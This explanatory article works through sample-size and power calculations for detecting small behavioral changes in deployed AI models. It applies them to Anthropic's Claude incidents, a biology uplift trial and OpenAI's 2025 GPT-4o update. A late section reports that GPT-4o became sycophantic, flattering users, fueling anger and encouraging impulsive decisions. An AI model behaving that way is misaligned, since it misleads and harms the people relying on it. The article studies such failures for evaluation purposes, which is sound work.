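# How Many Observations It Takes to Detect Small Behavioral Differences in Deployed AI Models

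## Rates, errors and the sample-size formula

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, either in a chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT or inside other software. Companies keep changing these models and the software and hardware around them, and any change can alter how often a model answers wrongly, refuses a request, gives harmful advice or finishes a programming task. Users notice the large changes. Small differences between versions, groups of users or periods, of around a percentage point, are called behavioral edges. Finding one requires scoring many answers and deciding whether the gap between two rates is larger than chance alone would plausibly produce. Statisticians worked out how to do this long before chatbots existed, for factories that counted defective parts and hospitals that compared treatments.

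Suppose a model gave bad answers in 1.0 percent of cases last month and 1.2 percent this month. Whether this is good evidence that the model changed depends on how many answers testers scored. If they scored 1,000 each month, bad answers rose from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance. If they scored a million each month, bad answers rose from 10,000 to 12,000, an increase too large to plausibly be chance. The problem is to find how many answers, between 1,000 and a million, are enough to distinguish a real change of this size from chance.

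### A coin with an unknown rate

Each scored answer, or observation, can be modeled as a flip of a biased coin that comes up bad with probability p and fine with probability 1 − p. Testers don't know p. They see only the share of bad answers among the n they scored, and that share would be a little different if they scored another n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Testers want to know the rate in that population, and the test score is a noisy estimate of it.

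How noisy? Write 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. The variance of a single answer (its average squared distance from the mean) is then p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and a square root turns the result back into the units of a rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 10,000 answers and a rate of 1.0 percent, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points. At 1.2 percent it is 0.11. In large samples, the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as many answers only halve it. This is the main reason small differences take so many answers to detect.

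When testers compare two months, both estimates have sampling error, and for independent samples the variances add. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), or about 0.15 percentage points with 10,000 answers in each month. The observed rise of 0.2 points is 1.36 standard errors.

### What the p-value means

The usual test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the rate did not change. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as wide as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. For a gap of 1.36 standard errors in either direction, it is about 0.175. So if nothing had changed, about 17 or 18 of every 100 such comparisons would still show a gap at least this wide. Testers choose a cutoff beforehand, called alpha or the false alarm rate, and report a difference only when the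 p-value is at or below it. The cutoff is usually 0.05, so they would not report this difference.

*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of these statistics, two of which apply here. A p-value of 0.175 does not mean there is a 17.5 percent chance that the model is unchanged, because the calculation assumes that it is unchanged. A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that nothing happened. The paper recommends looking at the confidence interval, which here is 0.2 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or from a fall of 0.09 points to a rise of 0.49. The data are consistent with a slightly better model and with one that gives nearly 50 percent more bad answers than before, so announcing "no change" would be falsely reassuring.

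The opposite mistake is to treat a small p-value as proof. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that a p-value below 0.05 does not establish that a difference is real, large or of any practical importance. With a million answers a month, a rise from 1.00 to 1.03 percent would pass the test, but statistics can't determine whether three extra bad answers in 10,000 justify action.

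### False alarms, misses and power

A test can produce a false alarm, which is a report of a difference that does not exist, or a miss, which is a failure to report one that does. Statisticians write alpha for the probability of a false alarm when there is no difference, beta for the probability of a miss when there is one, and power for 1 − beta. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the conventional choices as an alpha of 5 or 1 percent and a power of 80 or 90 percent. A tester may well prefer more false alarms and fewer misses when a miss means that a harmful model stays in use.

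Power always refers to a difference of a stated size. If the bad-answer rate truly rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, a comparison with 10,000 answers per month would have a power of about 27 percent, which means it would miss the rise nearly three times in four. The testers could have calculated this before scoring any answers.

Even when two studies of the same real effect each have 80 percent power, they will often disagree without either team having made a mistake. Greenland and colleagues point out that both studies will detect the effect only 64 percent of the time, and that in 32 percent of cases one will detect it and the other will not.

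### Deriving the formula

The sample must be large enough for the test to meet its targets for both false alarms and misses. Let δ be the true difference and SE the standard error of the observed difference, and suppose we declare a difference whenever the observed one exceeds some cutoff.

If the model's behavior hasn't changed, observed differences scatter around zero. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, split equally between the two directions, the cutoffs must be z(α/2) standard errors on either side of zero. For α = 0.05, z(α/2) is 1.96.

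If the rate did change by δ, observed gaps scatter around δ. For 80 percent of them to exceed the cutoff, the cutoff must be z(β) = 0.84 standard errors below δ.

The same cutoff has to satisfy both, so the distance from zero to δ is the sum of the two stretches:

δ = (z(α/2) + z(β)) × SE

Put in the standard error of a difference, with n observations in each group, and solve for n:

n per group = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

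Kim (2016), in *Statistical notes for clinical researchers*, uses this formula to compare rates of 20 and 30 percent and gets 291 per group. Hickey and colleagues present a slightly different version, which sets the cutoff using the average of the two rates. It gives 294, a negligible difference, and Kim got the same 294 from the statistics program G*Power.

For the model with the bad answers, the squared sum is 7.85, the two variances add up to 0.0218, and the squared difference is 0.000004. This gives a required sample of about 42,700 answers in each month, or 85,400 in all. Testers who scored 10,000 a month had less than a quarter of the number they needed. The requirement rises to about 57,100 per month at 90 percent power, and to about 63,500 at 80 percent power with an alpha of 0.01.

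The table gives the formula's results for several pairs of rates, at an alpha of 0.05 and 80 percent power.

| Rate before | Rate after | Difference in points | Observations per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 9,800 |
| 50% | 51% | 1 | 39,200 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 11% | 1 | 14,700 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 2,300 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 | 42,700 |
| 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 | 163,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 23,500 |

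### The inverse-square law

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the required sample, and cutting it to a tenth increases the sample roughly a hundredfold. With a base rate of 50 percent, detecting a change to 52 percent requires 9,800 observations, and detecting a change to 51 percent requires 39,200. When the base rate is near 1 percent, halving the difference multiplies the sample by 3.8 instead of 4, because the variance of the second rate also shrinks a little.

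Many published comparisons of models have too few observations to support the differences they report. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analyzing model evaluations, notes that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. In a public ranking that it re-analyzes, a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models in a ranking usually answer the same questions, so a paired comparison can need fewer questions than the 9,800 in the table. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, assuming paired answers and graded rather than right-or-wrong scores, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

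### Why rare behavior is both cheaper and dearer

Detecting a change of one percentage point takes 39,200 observations per group at a base rate of 50 percent but only 2,300 at a base rate of 1 percent. The difference comes from the term p(1 − p), which peaks at 50 percent, where each answer is as unpredictable as a fair coin flip, and falls almost to p itself when the behavior is rare. A one-point change is therefore easier to detect in a model that nearly always behaves well, because there is less random variation to obscure it.

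But a one-point increase doubles a rate of 1 percent and raises a rate of 50 percent by only a fiftieth. If the relative change is held fixed instead, the order reverses, and rarer behaviors need more observations. Detecting a doubling takes about 200 observations per group from a base rate of 10 percent, 2,300 from 1 percent, and 23,500 from 0.1 percent. When a rare behavior goes from p to 2p, the variances sum to about 3p and the squared difference is p², so n is roughly 23.5/p. At that sample size, the testers should expect about 24 bad answers in the group before the change and 47 in the group after it, however rare the behavior is. Rarer behaviors need larger samples because it takes more observations to collect that many bad answers.

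"A small increase in a rare harm" is an incomplete specification unless it says whether small means a tenth of a percentage point or a tenth of the base rate. At a base rate of 1 percent, the two are the same increase, and detecting it takes 163,100 observations per group. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, an increase of a tenth of a point doubles the rate, while detecting an increase of a tenth of the rate would take about 1.6 million observations per group.

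### Significant at 1.96, detectable at 2.80

The significance cutoff and the minimum detectable effect are both multiples of the standard error and are easy to confuse. An observed gap is statistically significant at the 0.05 level once it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the test detects with the stated power, and for 80 percent power it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The same 2.8 appears in R4DS's *General Principles of design (proportions)*, a page of study notes on experimental design. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would fall below the cutoff, so the test would have only 50 percent power.

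With 42,700 answers per month, the cutoff for significance is an observed gap of 0.14 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 0.2 points. An observed gap of 0.16 points would therefore be significant even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, and it would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason. With 10,000 answers per month, the minimum detectable effect is a rise of about 0.43 points, from 1.0 to 1.43 percent.

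Testers often cannot choose n, because the benchmark already exists or the month being studied is over. They can still run the formula backwards to find the smallest difference the data could have revealed, which is how *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the minimum detectable effect. It repeats an example of Miller's in which testers have only 198 questions. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, because the averages then contain less of the randomness in individual answers. Further repeats soon stop helping, because they don't reduce the randomness in which 198 questions the test contains.

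*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how AI memories drift between models, applies this calculation to its own null result. With 172 observations, it found a difference of 0.009 on its drift score, but its minimum detectable effect was about 0.033. Under the inverse-square law, detecting an effect nearly four times smaller takes about 14 times as much data, and the paper's own estimate is 10 to 15 times. It concludes that the result is at least as consistent with an effect too small to detect as with no effect.

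*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional narratives sway the decisions of language models. With 20 runs per condition and an approval rate of 35 percent, it reports a minimum detectable effect of about 44 points (the formula gives 42), so the test could reliably detect a story's effect only if the story raised approvals to almost 80 percent. Over all 14,618 runs, the minimum drops to 2.2 points. The paper also gives 1.6 points for the same data, which is what the formula yields for 14,618 runs in each condition instead of in total. Mistaking the total for the size of each group makes the minimum detectable effect look smaller than it is by a factor of √2.

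### When the base rate is already known

Sometimes only one side of the comparison is uncertain. A company may have scored so many past answers that its old rate is, for practical purposes, exact, or a contract may name a maximum rate. Then only the new sample contributes noise. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute, gives the formula for this case:

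N = [(z(α/2) × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z(β) × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ]²

In its example, 10 percent of a production line's parts are defective, and the manager wants to detect a rise to 20 percent with 90 percent power. The manager cares only about rises, so the test puts the whole 5 percent alpha on that side and uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. This requires inspecting 102 parts, or 112 after correcting for defects coming in whole numbers.

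With a known base rate of 1.0 percent, the two-sided version of the formula gives about 20,500 answers to detect a rise to 1.2 percent. Testers who must measure both months need 85,400 in total, about four times as many, in line with the rule of thumb in R4DS. The total quadruples because a second noisy rate doubles the variance, which doubles the size of each group, and testers need two groups instead of one.

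Last month's 1.0 percent came from a sample, so it isn't known exactly. Kim's formula can account for that uncertainty because it also handles groups of unequal size. With 100,000 answers on file from last month, the testers would need about 28,900 this month.

### Where the bell curve fails

These calculations all use the normal approximation, which assumes that observed rates follow a bell curve around the true rate. This assumption fails when there are few bad answers. One bad answer in 100 gives an interval from −0.95 to 2.95 percent, although a rate can't be negative. No bad answers in 100 gives a standard error of zero and therefore an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to err.

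In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to test the usual 95 percent interval, which relies on the bell-curve approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and generated test results from them. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time instead of 95. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that gives a range of 0.2 to 5.4 percent for one bad answer in 100.

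Miller recommended the ordinary standard error for evaluations with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that it works with thousands. They argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. This argument seems hard to rebut. For rare behaviors, the total number of questions is a poor guide to whether the approximation is reliable. Kim's rule of thumb is that each group should have more than five expected events, which at a rate of 0.1 percent means more than 5,000 answers per group. When fewer events are expected, Kim uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probabilities directly from the counts. This test needs more data. Distinguishing 5 percent from 30 percent takes 39 observations per group, compared with 33 under the approximate formula.

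### What the formula assumes

The formula holds when testers fix the sample size in advance, look at the result once, score independent observations and test one hypothesis. People who monitor a deployed model rarely meet all four conditions. Answers to related questions tend to succeed or fail together, so 10,000 answers can contain only as much information as far fewer independent ones. A team that checks its results every morning gets a new chance of a false alarm each day, and if it stops as soon as the results look alarming, its false-alarm rate is no longer 5 percent. E-values, a different measure of evidence, were developed partly to make such stopping safe. A team that tests 100 unchanged behaviors at an alpha of 0.05 should expect about five to look changed.

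## Two faults in Claude that evaluations missed, August 2025 and April 2026

In 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, and those requests got worse answers. The fault lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on Anthropic's status page. Anthropic's fuller account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), puts the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests at 0.8 percent at first. The share grew after a routine change to load balancing on August 29 and reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

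Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback, and it started investigating only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then two unrelated faults with different symptoms were also degrading answers. Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline that users described.

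### How a fault disappears into an average

If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests by d, the overall success rate falls by only f × d, an effect called dilution. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting the fault takes roughly 1/f² times as many observations as it would if the fault affected every request.

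Anthropic published no success rates, so this example assumes invented ones. Claude succeeds on 80 percent of requests on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones, a difference any user would notice. The table shows how many scored requests from before and after the fault began would be needed to detect the fall in the overall success rate (alpha 0.05, power 80 percent).

| Share of requests misrouted | Overall success rate | Requests per group |
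|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 80 |
| 16% | 76.8% | 2,600 |
| 0.8% | 79.84% | 980,000 |
| 0.18% | 79.96% | 19 million |

The last row covers Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, which also offers Claude and where Anthropic reports that misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent. In the worst hour, a modest test could have found the fault from the average alone. In the first weeks, it would have taken nearly two million scored requests in total. The testers would also have needed to know when the fault began, which is harder than confirming that a change happened.

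Anthropic says its evaluations missed problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Recovery also dilutes the measured effect. If Claude repairs three out of four errors before it finishes a task, the user sits through all the errors and repairs, but a score for the finished task reflects only a quarter of the damage, so the sample has to be 16 times as large.

### Comparing servers instead of months

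When 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall average mixes 8 affected requests with every 992 unaffected ones. Testers can avoid this dilution by stratifying, or splitting the requests by server type and comparing the two groups. The difference is then the full 20 points, and about 80 scored requests from each type of server are enough to detect it. Finding 80 misrouted requests means searching the logs of about 10,000 requests, but testers need to score only 160 of them. If they already know the success rate on the correct servers almost exactly from past traffic, 36 misrouted requests are enough.

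Somebody has to think of splitting by server type, but testers who didn't know the cause could try 20 splits, by hardware, region, input length and so on, and divide alpha by 20 to limit false alarms. The requirement would rise from 80 requests per group to about 150, still far below 980,000. Anthropic had a more practical difficulty. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, and without that access it is hard to score the conversations or see what the bad ones have in common.

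Some faults can be detected without statistics. Sending a short request to a server meant for long ones is an error whatever the answer looks like, and a single log entry is enough to prove it. The software developer Mike Hearn made a similar complaint about one of the other two faults, a compiler bug. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, he pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check code against a known right answer, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was simply to rely more on evaluations. Hearn seems right about bugs of this kind, and evaluations are most useful for faults nobody has thought to write a check for.

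### Sticky routing and clustered observations

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in that conversation were likely to go there too. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, and some were affected much more than others. That helps explain why some users were furious while others saw nothing wrong.

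It also complicates the figure of 80 requests, which assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the 80 misrouted requests come from four programming sessions of 20 requests each. One of the four users may have an unusually difficult project, and then 20 of the 80 requests fail more often for a reason unrelated to the server. For sessions of equal size, the required number of observations grows by a factor known as the design effect:

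design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of requests per session and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two requests in the same session. With 20 requests per session and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the testers need about 530 misrouted requests instead of 80, from about 27 sessions.

Sticky routing ties each session to a server, so testers have to compare different users with different projects. If Anthropic's system had chosen a server at random for every request, many sessions would have used both good and bad servers. Testers could then have compared the two within the same project, and the project's difficulty would have canceled out.

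Miller recommends clustered standard errors for data like these. The calculation starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs i ≠ j that share a cluster, counting each pair in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. If two requests in a session tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average usually have the same sign, so the products are usually positive and the standard error grows. If the requests are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving the ordinary formula. When all the observations in a cluster are identical, the cluster counts as one observation.

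The correction can be large even in ordinary benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller scored Anthropic models on it, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which translates 250 math problems into ten languages, but only 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H, so testers have to calculate the correction for each test.

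### Three changes to Claude Code

In March 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse, this time mostly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Its evaluations had already shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic thought the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

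On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting it on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing what it was doing. Code reviews, automated tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff did not catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

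On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from Claude's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

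The lower effort setting and the deletion bug were active together for almost two weeks. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The deletion bug's effect was also diluted, since the bug occurred only in sessions that someone had left for an hour and resumed.

A 3 percent drop could mean a fall from 60 to 57 percent of tasks solved, which takes about 4,200 tasks per version to detect with two independent samples. It could also mean a fall of 3 percent of the original rate, from 60 to 58.2 percent, which takes about 11,700 tasks per version. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real programming problems, has 500 tasks. Two independent samples of that size would detect the 3-point fall about 16 percent of the time.

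Anthropic does not report how many tasks either set of evaluations contained, so we can't conclude that the first set was too small. It may instead have lacked the kind of task that a word limit harms. The 3 percent drop could also be due to chance, because a team that looks through enough evaluations will find one where scores fell at random. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance less likely, but they presumably attempted the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. Anthropic was probably right to act without waiting for better evidence, since removing two sentences from a prompt takes almost no effort.

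### Pairing the answers

The figure of 4,200 tasks applies when each version attempts its own random selection. Testers usually give both versions the same tasks, which allows a much better analysis.

Suppose 1,000 tasks go to Claude with the old prompt and again with the new one, with these results:

| | New prompt succeeds | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt succeeds | 535 | 65 |
| Old prompt fails | 35 | 365 |

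The old prompt solves 600 tasks and the new one 570. If the testers treat the rates of 60 and 57 percent as coming from two separate samples, the p-value is 0.17 and they would report no difference. But on 900 of the tasks, both prompts succeeded or both failed, so those tasks don't show which prompt is better. Of the other 100, the old prompt alone solved 65 and the new prompt alone solved 35. If the prompts were equally good, each of these 100 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.4 percent. Analyzed this way, the same data give clear evidence of a decline.

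The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this kind of test in 1947. The number of tasks it needs is approximately

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (r − δ²) / δ²

where r is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. With r at 10 percent, detecting a 3-point drop takes about 860 tasks instead of 4,200. If the results of the two versions were unrelated, they would disagree on 48.6 percent of the tasks, and the formula would return the old figure.

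Miller derives the same advantage for scores of any kind, including graded ones. The variance of a paired difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to score low on the same questions. The reduction, which Miller calls "free", takes no additional answers, but it does require keeping the score for every question, not only the average.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used McNemar's test to check whether making a model cheaper to run also makes it worse. In one experiment, they stored part of the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 8-bit numbers, and its accuracy over 25,282 benchmark questions fell by 0.79 percentage points. The drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, which is not significant in a two-sided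 test, but more than 4 if the answers are paired by question.

They also found that rerunning the same model, or moving it to different hardware, changed whether an answer was right on 1.3 to 2.8 percent of questions. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding them in a different order can change which word the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A compressed version of the same Llama model disagreed with the original on 8.7 percent of questions with no measurable loss of accuracy, because the gains and losses balanced.

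Kübler and colleagues conclude that their tests can confidently identify drops of 0.3 percent, which slightly overstates their evidence. Their example is a larger Llama model, for which the three tests gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They flag a model if any of the three falls below 0.05, a rule that could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15 percent. The drop may well be real, but if its true size matches the observed one, a repeat with 20,282 questions would have only about a 65 percent chance of detecting it with the simplest test.

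Their advice to discard questions on which models never disagree is more useful. They ran the small Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in the answers, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions came out the same way every time. The remaining questions still included 1,662 of the 1,864 on which the original and the 8-bit version disagreed. Discarding the others cuts the number of questions nearly in half, although the shortened test no longer measures accuracy on the original mix.

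### Asking the same question again

Programming agents, which work through a task in many steps, vary much more from run to run than the Llama models did. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a small early difference grew into a different strategy. A 3-point drop between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

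Averaging several runs of each task reduces this randomness. Miller's power formula shows by how much:

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (ω² + σ²(A)/K + σ²(B)/K) / δ²

K is the number of times each model answers each question. The σ² terms measure the randomness in a single answer to a given question, and ω² measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Increasing K reduces the contribution of the σ² terms but not that of ω².

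Miller's figure of about 970 questions for a 3-point difference is based on an arithmetic error that sets ω² at 1/9. The example assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no randomness in the answers and a correlation of 0.5. The variance of such scores is 1/12, so ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, and the correct number of questions is about 730. Miller's recommended minimum of 1,000 questions is still sensible, though it is too low for right-or-wrong scores.

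Suppose each model's true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so that σ² is 1/6 for each model. The table gives the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference. The correlation is between the two models' true success rates across questions, and it should be high when comparing one model under two slightly different prompts.

| Runs per question | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.95 |
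|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,630 | 2,980 |
| 4 | 1,450 | 800 |
| 10 | 1,020 | 360 |
| No limit | 730 | 70 |

With a single run of each question, pairing helps less than in the 1,000-task example because most of the disagreements are random. Repeating each question makes the advantage of comparing similar versions very large. Repeats reduce the number of questions needed, but ten runs of 1,020 questions make 10,200 runs for each model, compared with 3,630 when every question is new. Testers who can easily write more questions should do that, and those with a fixed benchmark should repeat the ones they have.

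*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how large these two kinds of noise are in practice, which Miller could not draw on in 2024. It used more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On the math test MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. On SWE-bench Verified, for two versions of a model that had started training from the same point, the question error was about a sixth of the answer error. The table's columns correspond to ratios of about a half and a sixth, so they are realistic.

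Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one run per question, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), half that of two separate samples. Detecting the drop from 60 to 57 percent would then take about 2,100 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models scoring around 50 percent must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These are cutoffs for significance, and the minimum detectable effects are over 40 percent larger. Wang's data all come from tests with right answers, and the analysis does not correct for clustering, so the rule may not hold for other measures, such as rates of harmful advice in long conversations.

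Miller advises against trying to get the same benefit with less computation by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of its word choice. For example, a model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to be right on questions where that chance was above one half and certain to be wrong on the rest. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. The test also no longer measures the model as people use it. Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, where Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs.

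All these methods assume that both versions were tested under the same conditions. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes an Anthropic experiment in which scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the least and the most computing resources. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but it came from the resources rather than the model. If last month's test ran on larger machines than this month's, more runs will make the testers more confident in a mistaken conclusion about the model.

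### Behavior that the tests do not contain

As f shrinks, 1/f² grows without limit, and at f = 0 no sample is large enough. An evaluation that runs every programming task straight through never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it could not have detected Anthropic's deletion bug, however many tasks it ran.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, including those of behavior. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three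 days later.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Testing with more users would not have helped, because the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a model becomes more flattering. Ten times as many users would have given the company a more precise estimate of how much people enjoyed the update, and so a stronger reason to release it. OpenAI had added the thumbs ratings to the model's training as well, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

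The contrary evidence came from a few expert testers, who thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A few impressions are poor evidence of how often a behavior occurs, but the testers were at least looking at the behavior that had changed.

A small evaluation aimed at sycophancy might have been enough. OpenAI published no rates, but if the model had gone from praising 10 percent of bad plans to praising 20 percent, about 200 test conversations with each version would have been enough to detect the change. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

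## A biology trial with 153 novices that found no significant effect

A study can measure the right behavior and still be inconclusive if successes are too rare. This happened to Active Site, a research group that tested in the summer of 2025 whether AI models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse to make a virus. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organization that worked on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own fields, but it was unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do more in an actual laboratory.

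*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, for which Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Because the assignment was random, the groups could differ in talent or motivation only by chance, which a p-value takes into account. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

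Before the work began, Active Site registered the primary outcome by which it would judge the trial, which was completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value was 0.759, which is above one half because the test was one-sided, testing only for a benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly worse.

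### How the trial lost its power

Active Site planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. By the sample-size formula, detecting that difference with 90 percent power at a one-sided alpha of 0.05 requires about 75 people per group, almost exactly the number in the trial.

The 18.8 percent came from combining assumed success rates for three tasks, so errors in those rates compounded. For the internet group, Active Site assumed 53 percent for cell culture, 58.5 percent for molecular cloning and 42 percent for virus production. The actual rates were 55, 18 and 12 percent. The cell culture assumption was close, but the other two were more than three times the actual rates.

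Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual completion rate, 6.6 percent. They state effects as odds ratios, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). An odds ratio of 2 means that AI doubles the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate to 12.3 percent. The trial had about 36 percent power to detect that increase. It had 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to 17.4 percent. By the ordinary formula, the minimum detectable effect at 80 percent power was a rise to about 20 percent, three times the internet group's rate.

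Low completion is only part of the explanation. The expected effect was also very large, a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, which is an odds ratio of 2.9. Even if 18.8 percent of the internet group had finished, as expected, the trial would have had only about a 58 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Experts and professional forecasters surveyed for a companion study predicted lower rates, 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the other group. Detecting that difference would have required about 115 people per group. Active Site would have needed about 440 per group to detect an odds ratio of 2 with 90 percent power at the actual completion rate.

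### What nine completions can rule out

The uncertainty in a risk ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

SE(log ratio) = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

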